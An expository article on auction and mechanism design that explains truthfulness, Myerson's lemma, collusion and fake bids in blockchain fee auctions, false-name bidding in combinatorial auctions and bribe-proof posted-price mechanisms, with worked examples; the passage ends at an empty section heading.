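# Auctions that withstand coalitions and fake identities: incentive tests for groups of bidders and miners, ex post and ex ante

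## Why is it not enough that no single bidder can gain by lying?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that designs rules for people who hold private information and will use it to their own advantage. Auctions are its best-known application. In an auction, the mechanism is the set of rules that turns bids into an allocation (who gets what) and payments. Much of auction theory looks for mechanisms under which a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the goods are worth to her. This property guards against one bidder acting alone, but not against bidders who pay each other or an auctioneer who slips bids into his own auction. In some auctions with this property, one person can still profit by posing as several bidders. Blockchains, the shared public ledgers behind currencies such as Bitcoin, sell their space in auctions where all of this is easy to do, and researchers have built a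 family of tests to identify which mechanisms resist these manipulations.

### The second-price auction

In the basic model, each bidder has a private value, the most she would pay for the good. *Optimal Auction Design* (Myerson, 1981) distinguishes two reasons why others may not know this value. They may not know how much she enjoys looking at a painting, or what she has found out about whether it is an old master or a copy. A rival who learns her value should revise his own only in the second case. The private-values model covers only the first case, so learning what others would pay may change how someone bids, but not what the good is worth to him. A bidder's utility is her value minus her payment if she wins, and zero if she loses and pays nothing.

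In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, trace the design to the economist William Vickrey in 1961 and explain why it works. A winner cannot affect the price she pays. Her bid determines only whether she wins, so by bidding her true value she wins exactly when the price is worth paying.

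The rule extends to several identical goods. Suppose there are two places for sale and three people who each want one, with values of 10, 8 and 5. The two highest bidders win and each pay the third-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, the price is 5 and the seller receives 10. The bidders with values of 10, 8 and 5 get utilities of 5, 3 and 0.

None of them can do better alone. The 10-bidder and the 8-bidder each get a place at a price of 5 with any bid above 5, and lose it with any bid below. The 5-bidder could win by bidding more than 8, but he would then pay 8, the new third-highest bid, for a place worth 5 to him. The same reasoning works for other values, because each bidder faces a price equal to the second-highest of the *other* bids. If she bids honestly, she wins a place when that price is below her value and loses when it is above. Bidding one's true value is therefore best for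 a single bidder, whatever the others bid. Economists call such a mechanism truthful, or dominant-strategy incentive compatible.

### Myerson's lemma

A designer who wants truthfulness has little freedom in setting prices. Myerson proved the result behind this for averages over the other bidders' values; Brown University's *Myerson's Payment Characterization* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves the version that holds for every possible set of other bids. Fix the others' bids. Write $x_i(b_i)$ for the probability that bidder $i$ wins when she bids $b_i$, and $p_i(b_i)$ for her expected payment, with a bid of zero paying nothing. The mechanism is truthful if and only if $x_i$ never falls as the bid rises and

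$$p_i(b_i) = b_i\,x_i(b_i) - \int_0^{b_i} x_i(t)\,dt .$$

In words, raising a bid must never lower the chance of winning, and the rule for who wins at each bid determines the payments. If the mechanism uses no randomness, the formula means that a winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, as Chung, Roughgarden and Shi (2024) explain in *Collusion-Resilience in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*. For the bidder who bids 10, $x$ jumps from 0 to 1 at a bid of 5, so the integral up to 10 is 5 and the payment is 10 − 5 = 5. The formula also covers lotteries. If a bidder had an even chance of winning with a bid between 4 and 8, and was certain to win above 8, a bid of 10 would cost 10 − (2 + 2) = 6.

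The proof compares two possible values, a high one $v$ and a low one $t$. Someone with value $v$ must not gain by bidding $t$, and someone with value $t$ must not gain by bidding $v$. Together the two conditions give

$$v\,[x(v)-x(t)] \;\ge\; p(v)-p(t) \;\ge\; t\,[x(v)-x(t)] .$$

Since $v$ is larger than $t$, the outer terms can be in that order only if $x(v)$ is at least $x(t)$, which is the first half of the lemma. As $t$ approaches $v$, the outer terms close in on the middle one, so each small increase in the chance of winning must raise the payment by that increase times the bid at which it occurs. Adding up these payment increases gives the payment formula.

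Without randomness, a winner's price therefore cannot depend on her own bid. If the price is to respond to demand, it has to depend on other people's bids. This protects the second-price auction against a single bidder who lies, but it also leaves the auction vulnerable, because a bidder who cannot change the price with her own bid may be able to change it with someone else's.

### How a blockchain sells its space

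A blockchain grows one block at a time, and each block has room for a limited number of transactions. Users attach a bid to each transaction they want recorded, and the transaction fee mechanism (TFM) is the auction that decides which transactions get in and what their users pay. Theorists usually simplify this to a block with *k* equal places and users who want one place each, though real transactions differ in size and traders often care about their order. The miner is whoever chooses the contents of the block. Wu, Shi and Chung (2023), in *Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design*, use "miner" for both proof of work, where computers race to solve a puzzle for the right to add a block, and proof of stake, where that right depends on coins put up as a deposit.

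The miner who runs this auction differs from a textbook auctioneer. In *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Roughgarden, 2021), the miner has complete control over which transactions go into the block, and can add fake ones, at no cost, that nobody can tell from real ones. The miner cannot set the prices, because the blockchain's software computes them from the contents of the block, so a dishonest miner can manipulate the auction only through those contents. Anyone can also post bids under any number of names, and the mechanism has no advance list or count of bidders.

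The software can read only the block, so a losing bid can set the price only if the block includes it. *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (Chung and Shi, 2021) therefore describes a second-price auction on a blockchain in which the block includes one more bid than it confirms. That last bid only sets the price. In the running example, the block includes all three bids and confirms two. If the last slot is empty, the price is zero.

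A side contract is a private deal about how to bid and how to share the proceeds. In an ordinary auction, a bribed bidder might take the money and bid as he pleases, and the briber could hardly complain to a court. On a blockchain, strangers can make the deal binding with a smart contract, a program that releases a payment when a stated condition holds. The protocol can also burn part or all of a payment, which destroys the coins so that the miner does not receive them. Roughgarden likens this to a share buyback, since it makes everyone else's coins slightly scarcer. Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, has burned the main part of its fees since August 2021. If a user with value *v* pays *p*, of which the protocol burns *q*, the user gains *v* − *p* and the miner gains *p* − *q*, so together they gain *v* − *q*. Money that passes between them cancels out, so only the burnt amount reduces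 their joint gain.

### Three ways to move the price

With the same three users and no burning, these are the payoffs, before any side payment, when some of the players cooperate or cheat.

| What happens | Price | 10-bidder | 8-bidder | 5-bidder | Miner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| The 5-bidder withdraws | 0 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| The miner adds a fake bid of 7.99 | 7.99 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 15.98 |
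| The 5-bidder bids 7.99 | 7.99 | 2.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 15.98 |

The 10-bidder pays the 5-bidder to withdraw, the price drops to zero, and their joint utility (the sum of their gains, which they can divide by side payments) rises from 5 to 10. Any bribe between 0 and 5 leaves both better off. The 8-bidder gains as much from the lower price as the 10-bidder does, without paying a bribe, and the miner loses all its revenue from the sale. Auction houses knew such groups, called rings, long before blockchains. *Collusive Bidder Behavior at Single-Object Second-Price and English Auctions* (Graham and Marshall, 1987) finds that a ring of any size is viable in second-price and open ascending auctions of a single object, and that each member's payoff grows with the size of the ring. On a blockchain, Chung and Shi expect deals between users to be harder to arrange than deals with a miner, because users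 come and go while the big miners are well known. This judgement about practical difficulty explains why most work on fee auctions concentrates on collusion between miners and users.

The miner can submit a fake bid without a partner. He sees bids of 10, 8 and 5 and adds one of 7.99. It loses, so it costs nothing, but it replaces 5 as the third bid and raises revenue from 10 to 15.98. Roughgarden gives a similar example in which the block has room for three transactions and each pays the lowest bid included. With bids of 10, 8 and 3, an honest miner earns 9. A miner who replaces the lowest bid with a fake one of 8 earns 16, and the lowest bidder loses his place in the block. The claim that a losing fake bid is free depends on considering one block in isolation. Chung and Shi point out that on a chain like Bitcoin nobody can withdraw a transaction once it has been broadcast, so a fake one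 may win a place in a later block and pay real fees to a different miner.

The last deviation reaches the same price without a fake bid. The miner pays the 5-bidder to bid 7.99. He still loses and pays nothing, but the joint utility of the two rises from 10 to 15.98, so they have 5.98 to share. Wu and colleagues describe both deviations, and *Bayesian Mechanism Design for Blockchain Transaction Fee Allocation* (2022) also warns that the highest losing bidder can safely raise her bid as long as it stays below the lowest winning one. Strict identity checks would not prevent this, because the bid comes from a real user with a real transaction and nothing in the block shows that it was dishonest.

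In every row of the table the payoffs add up to 18, the combined value of the two winners. The places always go to the people who value them most, and the cheating only shifts money. But even a lone bidder has a reason to lie once he expects the cheating. The 8-bidder now pays 7.99, almost exactly what he bid. If he expects this, he will stop bidding 8, because a bid of 5.01 would still win him a place and the miner could then push the price no higher than about 5. The second-price auction is truthful when the auctioneer runs it as written and the other bids are fixed, and neither condition holds here.

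Other payment rules can remove the gain from fake bids, but they create other problems. Bitcoin uses a first-price auction, in which each winner pays her own bid. Roughgarden shows that a miner concerned only with the current block then gains nothing from fake bids, since nobody's price depends on anyone else's bid. But the auction is no longer truthful, because the 10-bidder would rather bid just enough to get in than bid 10. If the protocol instead burned both winners' payments in the example, the miner would earn nothing from a fake bid of 7.99, but it would also earn nothing from honesty. The 10-bidder could then pay it a small fee to leave the 5-bidder out of the block, without the 5-bidder's agreement. The price would fall to zero, and the joint utility of the miner and the 10-bidder would rise from 5 to 10.

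### What a test has to specify

Whether a mechanism is safe against groups depends on which groups are considered. In the unburned example, the miner can profit by cheating alone or with the 5-bidder, and the 10-bidder can profit by cheating with the 5-bidder. The miner and all three users together cannot, because two places can yield at most 18. Chung and colleagues observe more generally that a second-price auction without burning passes a test that considers only the coalition of everybody but fails the test for the miner alone.

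A test must also specify which moves the group can make. *A Small Collusion is All You Need* (2025) distinguishes between passive and active miners. A coalition with a passive miner can deviate only by changing its users' bids. An active miner can also add fake bids and leave out real ones, whether or not they come from coalition members. Paying the 5-bidder to bid 7.99 works even with a passive miner, but inserting the fake bid, or dropping the 5-bidder in the burning example, requires an active one.

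Whether colluders can gain also depends on what they know when they act. The fake bid of 7.99 was safe only because the miner had already seen the bid of 8. Suppose the miner had to commit to the fake bid first, and the real bids were then 10, 6 and 5. The fake bid would win a place, the third bid would be 6, and only the 10-bidder would pay. The miner would earn 6 instead of the 10 it would have earned by being honest. An ex post guarantee has to hold against players who have seen every bid, so it is harder to give than a Bayesian guarantee, which has to hold only on average, against players who know their own values but not the other bids. A Bayesian guarantee is ex ante only in the sense that the players act before they see those bids.

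Colluders may also not know each other's values. *Characterizing Off-Chain Influence Proof Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2025) contrasts a coalition whose members truthfully reveal their values to one another and to the miner with a setting in which the miner and users still act strategically toward one another. The withdrawal deal looks simple when both bidders know it is worth 5. If the 5-bidder does not know how much the 10-bidder would gain, he may demand 6, and the deal falls through.

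## How can one bidder gain by posing as several?

A deal between two bidders can fail because neither knows what it is worth to the other. A bidder who poses as two people avoids this problem, since she knows both sides' values and doesn't need to pay anyone to cooperate. Economists call a bid under an extra identity a false-name bid, and computer scientists call it a Sybil. In the second-price auctions described above, false names do not help a bidder who wants a single place. An extra bid that loses can only raise the price she pays, and one that wins buys a place she does not need. False names become useful when a bidder wants several goods.

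### Definition

*The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) studies auctions that sell several goods at once and accept bids on any bundle of them. Each bidder knows what every bundle is worth to her and holds a set of identifiers, such as email addresses. The auctioneer knows neither her values nor which identifiers belong to the same bidder. No two bidders share an identifier, so a bidder can bid under invented names but cannot impersonate a real rival.

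If a bidder uses $m$ names, which win the bundles $B_1,\dots,B_m$ and pay $p_1,\dots,p_m$, her utility is

$$v(B_1\cup\dots\cup B_m)-(p_1+\dots+p_m).$$

A bidder who uses several identifiers keeps everything she wins under any of them. An auction is false-name-proof if each bidder has a dominant strategy of reporting her true values under one identifier and leaving the rest idle. Ordinary truthfulness is the special case in which everyone has only one identifier. Under a false-name-proof auction, honest bidding must do at least as well as leaving every identifier idle, which yields zero, so an honest bidder never loses money.

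False names amount to collusion with imaginary partners, but an auction that withstands them may still be open to deals between distinct bidders.

### How two names pay less than one

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price auction to bundles. It allocates the goods so as to maximise the total value that the bids declare, and charges each winner for the loss that her presence causes the others. Write $W(S)$ for the highest total value that the auctioneer can reach with a set of bids $S$, and $v_i$ for the declared value of what bidder $i$ wins. Her payment is

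$$p_i = W(S\setminus i) - \big(W(S)-v_i\big),$$

which is what the others could have had without her, minus what they get with her. For a single good this is the second-highest bid. VCG is truthful as long as each person bids under one name.

Suppose the auction sells two goods, A and B. One bidder values each at 7 and the two together at 14. Her rival values the pair at 12 and has no use for either good alone. If she bids honestly under one name, she wins both goods and pays 12, the value her rival would have received without her.

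Now she splits her bid between two names, one offering 7 for A and the other 7 for B. Together they still beat the rival, 14 to 12. Without the first name, the rival would win both goods, and the other bidders' total declared value would be 12. With the first name, that total is 7, the second name's bid for B. The first name therefore pays 12 − 7 = 5. The second name also pays 5 by the same calculation, so the bidder pays 10 in total and saves 2. She saves because VCG counts each name's 7 as value to a separate bidder and subtracts it from what the other name owes.

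In this example the goods still go to the bidder who values them most. *False-Name Bidding and Economic Efficiency in Combinatorial Auctions* (Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta, 2014) gives an example in which they go to a company that values them half as much. One company values two broadband licences at $8 billion together but only $1 billion each, and a competitor values either licence, or both together, at $4 billion. The competitor wins nothing under one name, but if it uses two names and bids $8 billion for a different licence under each, it wins both and pays $1 billion for each. The licences are worth $4 billion to it, so it gains $2 billion.

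### Why no efficient auction is false-name-proof

A different payment rule cannot solve the problem. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof combinatorial auction is efficient, meaning that it always allocates the goods so that their total value is highest. Their proof assumes, for contradiction, that some auction has both properties, and then considers three situations. The proof runs as follows with the example's numbers.

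1. Ann wants only A, at 7. Carl wants only B, at 7. Bob wants the pair, at 12. Efficiency gives the goods to Ann and Carl, because 14 is more than 12. If Ann's value were 5.1 she would still have to win, because 12.1 is more than 12, and her price could not exceed 5.1 or she would rather stay away. An Ann with a value of 7 could always bid 5.1, so she too must pay at most 5.1. The same holds for Carl.
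2. Carl is not interested, and Ann now values each good at 7 and both at 14. Efficiency gives her both. She could instead have used two names to imitate the Ann and Carl of the first situation, and paid at most 10.2. If honesty is to be at least as good, her price under one name must also be at most 10.2.
3. Ann values each good at 5.5 and both at 11. Efficiency gives the pair to Bob, and an honest Ann gets nothing. But if she claims to value each good at 7, the bids are the same as in the second situation. She wins both goods for at most 10.2 and gains at least 0.8, so honesty is not her best strategy.

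In general, 7 can be any number $b$, and Bob's value can be any $b+c$ with $b>c$. The number 5.1 stands for $c$ plus a small amount $\varepsilon$, and 5.5 for anything between $c+\varepsilon$ and $(b+c)/2$. Ann needs only one name for the lie in the third situation. She gains from it because the auction had to cut the price in the second situation to stop her from using two names.

The proof depends on Bob, for whom the goods are complements, meaning that each is worth more to him if he also has the other. It also requires that honest bidding be the best strategy no matter what the other bids are.

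### When VCG is safe

Suppose a bidder uses two names, 1 and 2, against a set $Y$ of other bids. She could merge them into one bid that offers, for each bundle, the sum of what the two names offered. She would win the same goods, and her payment would change. Yokoo and colleagues show that the two names together pay more than the merged bid by

$$W(Y\cup 1)+W(Y\cup 2)-W(Y)-W(Y\cup\{1,2\}).$$

Against the rival who wants the pair at 12, the expression is 12 + 12 − 12 − 14 = −2, which matches the saving of 2 found above. A bidder never gains from false names if the expression is never negative, and a condition called concavity over bidders guarantees this. It requires that a newcomer add no more to the total value when more bidders are already present than when fewer are. This rival breaks the condition because name 2 adds nothing to $W$ when he is the only other bidder, but adds 2 when name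 1 is also present.

Concavity holds if the goods are gross substitutes for every bidder, meaning that when the prices of some goods rise, a bidder still wants any good she wanted before whose price has not changed. Identical units are gross substitutes if each further unit is worth no more to a bidder than the last. For example, if the rival instead wants only one good, either one, and values it at 6, the expression becomes 13 + 13 − 6 − 14 = 6. One name pays 6 for both goods, while two names pay 6 each, because the rival would get a good if either name were absent.

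The condition has to hold for the bids as well as the true values, because one bidder's foolish bid can make false names profitable for another. Even if every bidder has diminishing returns, so that a good adds less value to a larger bundle, false names can still be profitable under VCG. *Optimal Mechanism Design for Agents with DSL Strategies* (2022) cites an example.

A bidder who does not know what kind of rival she faces takes a risk by splitting her bid. Gafni, Lavi and Tennenholtz (2019), in *VCG Under False-name Attacks*, analyze this risk for two identical goods and bidders who each want either exactly one or exactly two. With two bidders, if the other bids honestly under one name, doing the same is best on average whenever the chance of wanting only one good is at least 2/3, however the values per good are distributed. With three or more bidders, no such threshold holds for every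 distribution.

### How much value false names destroy

An auctioneer who cares mainly about efficiency might accept some false names if the allocation stays close to efficient. Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta argue for keeping VCG on these grounds. They cite a 2010 result by Iwasaki and colleagues that, under a mild condition, every false-name-proof auction of $m$ goods in some cases achieves at most $2/(m+1)$ of the best possible total value, or about 18% with ten goods.

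Their own bound for VCG depends on how strongly the goods complement each other. A bidder's values are α near-submodular if adding a good to a bundle is worth at most α times as much as adding it to any smaller bundle contained in the first. Diminishing returns correspond to α = 1. The company with the licences has α = 7, since its first licence is worth $1 billion and its second adds $7 billion. At any Nash equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing only her own bids, VCG achieves at least $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the best possible total value, however many goods are for sale.

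The bound holds under either of two sets of assumptions. In the first, any number of bidders may use false names, but their values and bids must all be α near-submodular, and nobody may make bids that risk a loss. In the second, only one bidder uses false names, and she may make bids that risk a loss of any size.

In the proof for the cautious bidders, each bidder could switch to an honest bid under one name, and VCG would then charge her for the loss she causes the others. Near-submodularity limits the sum of these losses to α times the total declared value. Since no cautious bidder risks a loss of her own, the declared total is at most the true total. If $E$ is the total value at equilibrium and $O$ is the best possible, then $E \ge O-\alpha E$, which rearranges to the bound.

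The paper's appendix shows that Alkalay-Houlihan and Vetta's bound for the reckless bidder could not be much tighter. Take ten goods and α = 2. One bidder values each good at 1.01. The other values the first good he gets at 1 and each further one at 2, so the highest possible total value is 19, when he gets all ten. The first bidder bids under ten names, each offering 2 for a different good. She wins everything at a price of 1 per good, and the total value falls to 10.1.

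The guarantee does not cover the rival who values the pair at 12 and each good alone at zero, because no finite α describes him. It also applies only at an equilibrium, and Gafni and colleagues note that one may not exist.

### One good and free identities

Sellers do not always want the highest bidder to win. Concert organisers often sell tickets cheaply so that fans with little money have a chance, and blockchains choose block producers partly at random to keep power dispersed. In lotteries of this kind, a bidder can improve her chance of winning by entering under false names. If two people have an equal chance, one of them can raise hers from 1/2 to 2/3 by entering twice.

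Pan, Mazorra and colleagues (2024), in *On Sybil-Proof Mechanisms*, show how little room this leaves when a single good is for sale. They assume that each bidder's utility is her value times her chance of winning (or her share, if the good is divisible), minus her payment. They then impose five conditions:

- a bidder who bids zero pays nothing;
- the auction always allocates the whole good;
- it treats all bidders alike;
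- it is truthful;
- nobody gains by bidding honestly under her own name and adding one more bid, of any size, under a second name.

Only the second-price auction, with ties broken evenly, satisfies all five conditions. The last condition is weaker than the older one, false-name-proofness, which also covers bidders who lie under their first name or use more than two names. The theorem therefore rules out more auctions than it would if it required false-name-proofness.

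In the proof, a bidder with value $u$ faces $n$ rivals who all bid some lower amount $v$. If she loses with probability $1-x$, an extra bid of $v$ under a fake name gets an equal share of that probability, about $(1-x)/n$. She pays at most $v$ when the fake bid wins, so she gains at least $(u-v)(1-x)/n$. To make this unprofitable, the auction must give her at least that much more utility when she faces one fewer rival. These increases add up as the number of rivals falls to one. Because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit and her utility cannot, $1-x$ must come arbitrarily close to zero when $n$ is large. Anyone who bids above $v$ is then almost certain to win, so the price is close to $v$ and her utility is close to $u-v$. She must get at least as much against a single rival.

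Her utility also cannot exceed $u-v$. By Myerson's lemma, it is the integral of her winning probability over all bids from 0 to $u$. One of the two bidders always wins and the auction treats them alike, so her utility, averaged over all $v$ between 0 and $u$, is $u/2$. The average of $u-v$ is also $u/2$. Since her utility is never less than $u-v$, it must equal $u-v$, so the lower bidder has no chance of winning. An induction extends the result to more bidders.

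The theorem depends on each of its conditions. A seller who may keep the good can set a reserve price. A seller who doesn't need the auction to be truthful can use a first-price auction. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) points out that this format resists extra names as long as the bidder bids her true value under her own name. The theorem also fails for several identical goods when each bidder wants one. Pan and colleagues construct a Sybil-proof auction of two goods that picks two of the three bidders at random when the bids are 10, 8 and 6.

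The theorem also fails if honesty only has to be best on average. Pan and colleagues describe an auction with a "ticket price" that rises with the number of bids. If at least two bids reach the ticket price, a lottery among them picks the winner, who pays that price. Otherwise the auction is an ordinary second-price one. When values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the ticket price is 1/2 for two bids and 2/3 for three. A bidder with a value of 0.9 and one unknown rival expects to gain 0.425 by bidding honestly, but only about 0.21 if she also bids 0.9 under a second name. But if she knew that the rival had bid 0.6, she would add a fake bid of zero to raise the ticket price above his bid. She would then win for certain at a price of 0.6 and gain 0.3, instead of having an even chance of gaining 0.4.

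### Making identities costly

All these results assume that names are free. Pan and colleagues leave open how much more a designer could achieve if each one had a small cost. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, study such costs in a simpler setting, where players share a reward $R$ in proportion to the number of names they register. A player with $x$ names, facing $y$ others, gets

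$$\frac{x}{x+y}\,R-cx,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a name. With a reward of 10, a cost of 0.1 and three other names, one name yields 2.4 and two yield 3.8.

A small cost per name does not help the players as a group. In equilibrium, each of $n$ players registers about $(n-1)R/(n^2c)$ names at a cost of $c$ each, and together they keep only about $R/n$ of the reward $R$. For example, four players sharing a reward of 10 create about 75 names in total at 0.1 each, spend 7.5 on them and keep 2.5. If names cost a tenth as much, the players create ten times as many and again keep 2.5. Apart from rounding, $c$ affects the amount they keep only when it is high enough to make a second name unprofitable, which is above 1.5 in this example.

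The designer can instead shrink the reward as more names appear. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna show that the most generous rule that is safe against fake names, whatever a name costs, pays each name $R/2^{n-1}$ when there are $n$ names. A player who adds a second name halves the payment per name and so gains nothing. Four players share 5 of the original 10, but ten players share only about 0.2, less than the 1 they would have kept after the wasteful race for names.

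These results concern shared rewards and do not apply directly to VCG. In the 12-versus-10 example, charging more than 2 for the second name would deter the split, but the right charge depends on values the auctioneer does not know.

Budget limits can stop a bidder from gaining by using several names, which a fee per name does not do. *Sybil-Proofness of Generalized Adaptive Clinching and Implications for Blockchain Mechanism Design* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies auctions of a divisible good to bidders with fixed budgets. The price rises gradually, and a bidder secures part of the good whenever the others can no longer afford all that remains. A bidder never gains by splitting into any number of names, provided the budgets declared under those names add up to no more than her real budget. A blockchain can enforce this condition by making every bidder deposit her declared budget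 in advance.

### Why fee auctions are different

In the auctions of this section, whatever a false name wins is useful to the bidder using it. The bidder who splits her bid wants both goods and gets them, and the ticket buyer with two entries is happy if either wins. Theorists of blockchain fee auctions usually assume instead that a user wants one particular transaction in the block, and that a fake transaction is worth nothing to her even if it gets in. She can then gain from the fake only if it lowers the price of her real transaction or makes that transaction more likely to be included. A miner likewise profits from a fake bid only through what real users pay.

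This changes which rules are vulnerable. Suppose a blockchain filled a single place by drawing at random between two users. In the model of Pan and colleagues, a second name raises a user's chance of success from 1/2 to 2/3. In a fee auction, it lowers her chance from 1/2 to 1/3, because her fake transaction may take the only place and leave her real one out. The 2024 theorem therefore does not rule out lotteries for block space. The assumption that only the real transaction has value is less plausible for a trader who can submit the same trade from several accounts and profit from whichever gets in.

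## What survives when bidders can collude and pay each other?

In a coalition of separate people, a member who would lose from the plan will refuse to take part unless the others compensate her. Tests for coalitions therefore differ in whether they allow such side payments. We assume for now that the auctioneer is honest and only the bidders collude.

### Coalitions that cannot pay each other

A mechanism is group strategyproof if no coalition can misreport to make one member better off without making another worse off. The second-price auction fails this test. In the earlier example with values of 10, 8 and 5, the bidder with value 5 loses nothing by withdrawing, and the bidder with value 10 saves 5.

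Other mechanisms pass the test even though a coalition has a lot to gain. *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents* (Goldberg and Hartline, 2004) gives an example with a hundred possible buyers of a digital good that costs 100 to produce. The mechanism finds the largest number $k$ of people who each bid at least $100/k$, and sells to them at that price. One person values the good at 0.99, another at 100, and the other 98 at 1. If everyone is honest, only the person with a value of 100 buys, at a price of 100, and nobody gains anything. If the 0.99-bidder bids 1 instead, all hundred people buy at a price of 1. She loses 0.01 and the 100-bidder gains 99. Her loss makes the mechanism group strategyproof, but if the 100-bidder paid her any amount between 0.01 and 99, both would be better off.

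Goldberg and Hartline also show that a tiny change makes the second-price auction group strategyproof. With a small probability ε, the seller ignores the usual rules, picks one bidder at random for each good, and offers each of them a random price. A bidder who understates her value now risks missing a price she would have accepted, so withdrawing always lowers her expected profit. In the example with three bidders, if ε is 1%, the 5-bidder's withdrawal loses her less than 0.05 on average and gains the 10-bidder 4.95. Goldberg and Hartline doubt that this auction resists collusion much better than the original.

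Colluders can even get around it without money if they randomise. Suppose three bidders value a single item at 10, 9 and 1, and ε is negligible. Honest bidding gives the top bidder a gain of 1 and the others nothing. If the top two each bid a random amount between 1 and 2, each wins half the time and pays less than 2, so their expected gains are at least 4 and 3.5.

Group strategyproofness is very restrictive for deterministic auctions of a single item. *Characterizing pairwise strategy-proof rules in object allocation problems with money* (Shinozaki, 2022) adds only the mild condition that the auction neither helps nor harms someone who has no use for the item, and shows that the seller must then fix an order of bidders and a price for each one in advance, and sell to the first who accepts. The result is the same if only pairs can collude. But side payments defeat even this rule. If everyone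 faces a price of 2, a first bidder who values the item at 3 buys it and gains 1. A second bidder who values it at 10 could pay the first to decline, which would raise their joint utility from 1 to 8.

### Coalitions that can pay each other

Goldberg and Hartline propose a stricter test. A mechanism is $t$-truthful if no coalition of up to $t$ bidders can raise its total utility by misreporting, whatever the other bidders bid. If the total cannot rise, no side payments within the coalition can make every member better off, so the test applies however colluders bargain. For randomized mechanisms, utilities are averaged over the mechanism's random choices.

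The model covers any setting in which each participant either wins or loses and has a single private value for winning. Goldberg and Hartline prove that a mechanism is 2-truthful exactly when it posts prices. Without randomness, this means each bidder gets a take-it-or-leave-it price that does not depend on anyone's bid, though prices may differ between bidders. With randomness, a bidder's chance of winning may rise with her own bid, but the bids of others must not affect it.

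One half of the proof assumes that prices do not depend on bids. No member of a coalition can then change another member's utility, so each can do no better for the group than maximise her own, which she does by being honest. This holds for a coalition of any size.

### Why only posted prices survive

For the other half, take two bidders in a 2-truthful mechanism and fix everyone else's bids. One of them, the mover, considers raising her bid from her true value $v$ to $b$, while her partner bids honestly. Write $x(b)$ for her chance of winning with a bid of $b$. By Myerson's lemma, honest bidding gives her a utility equal to the integral of $x$ from 0 to $v$, and the lie costs her

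$$L(v,b)=(b-v)\,x(b)-\int_v^b x(t)\,dt\;\le\;(b-v)\,[x(b)-x(v)].$$

The inequality holds because her chance of winning never falls as her bid rises, so $x(t)$ is at least $x(v)$ everywhere between $v$ and $b$.

Let $G(v,b)$ be her partner's gain in utility when she changes her bid from $v$ to $b$. If $G(v,b)$ were larger than $L(v,b)$, he could pay her to lie and both would gain. So 2-truthfulness requires $G(v,b)\le L(v,b)$ for every $v$ and $b$.

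This still seems to leave room for a small gain. To rule it out, divide the distance from $v$ to $b$ into $k$ equal steps, $v=b_0<b_1<\dots<b_k=b$. The partner's total gain is the sum of his gains over the steps, because his utility depends on what the mover bids and not on what she really thinks the good is worth. Each step can therefore stand for a different possible mover, whose true value is $b_{l-1}$ and who considers bidding $b_l$. The mechanism has to be safe for all of them, so

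$$G(v,b)=\sum_{l=1}^{k}G(b_{l-1},b_l)\;\le\;\frac{b-v}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}\,[x(b_l)-x(b_{l-1})]=\frac{b-v}{k}\,[x(b)-x(v)].$$

Since $k$ can be arbitrarily large, the partner's gain cannot be positive. The same steps taken downward show that he also cannot gain when she lowers her bid from $b$ to $v$, so her bid does not affect his utility, whatever his value is. His utility is the integral of his own winning probability up to his value, so her bid cannot affect that probability. Changing the other bids one at a time extends the conclusion to everyone, so the mechanism must post prices.

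The steps work because the mover's loss from a lie shrinks much faster than the lie itself. Suppose her chance of winning rises steadily from 0 at a bid of 0 to 1 at a bid of 10. If her value is 4, a bid of 6 costs her 0.2 on average, and a partner who gained only 0.1 from it could not profitably compensate her. Now divide the range from 4 to 6 into 100 steps of 0.02. The partner's gain averages 0.001 per step, so at least one step gains the partner that much. A mover whose value is at the start of that step loses only 0.00002 by bidding at the end of it, so the partner can profitably bribe her. When the mechanism uses no randomness, the bidder to bribe is one whose value is almost equal to her price, since she hardly cares whether she wins.

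A 2-truthful mechanism must post prices, and posted prices withstand coalitions of any size, so a mechanism that is safe against every pair of bidders is also safe against every larger group. A similar result holds when the colluders include the miner. *Joint misrepresentation with bribes* (Bu, 2016) also derives posted prices when several objects are for sale and buyers' preferences need not be linear in money, though with some further requirements on the mechanism.

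### How far the argument reaches

The proof uses only the simplest kind of collusion, in which one person reports honestly and pays another to misreport. Schummer (2000), in *Manipulation through Bribes*, had already studied this case and called a mechanism bribe-proof if no such payment could benefit both people. His setting includes public projects and other collective decisions as well as auctions. He finds that, under broad conditions, a bribe-proof mechanism makes each person's payoff independent of what anyone else reports. This remains true even if only a fixed fraction of each bribe reaches the recipient.

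The decision can still depend on what people want when payoffs are independent. In one of Schummer's examples, the noise of an air conditioner costs the owner's neighbour 1. A rule that lets the owner run it whenever she pays the neighbour exactly 1 is bribe-proof, because the neighbour is equally well off either way. But if each person might value any outcome enough to prefer it to all others, only rules that ignore the reports are bribe-proof. *On the constancy of bribe-proof solutions* (Mizukami, 2003) reaches the same result under weaker conditions.

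Schummer also gives an exception. Suppose three people vote on a temperature, each loses 1 for every degree away from her ideal, and the median vote wins. If the ideals are 18, 20 and 23, the person who wants 23 could ask the median voter to vote for 21. She would gain 1 and he would lose 1, so no bribe could leave both better off. Even the smallest lie would hurt the median voter at least as much as it helped the briber. The exception disappears if some people care more strongly than others, or if the thermostat only has whole degrees and the median voter is indifferent between two of them. In an auction, the value of winning minus the price passes smoothly through zero, so there is always someone who would accept a small bribe.

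All these results assume that colluders know each other's values and keep their promises. Schummer describes this as the designer's worst case, and collusion is harder when cartel members hide their values from each other.

### What posted prices cost

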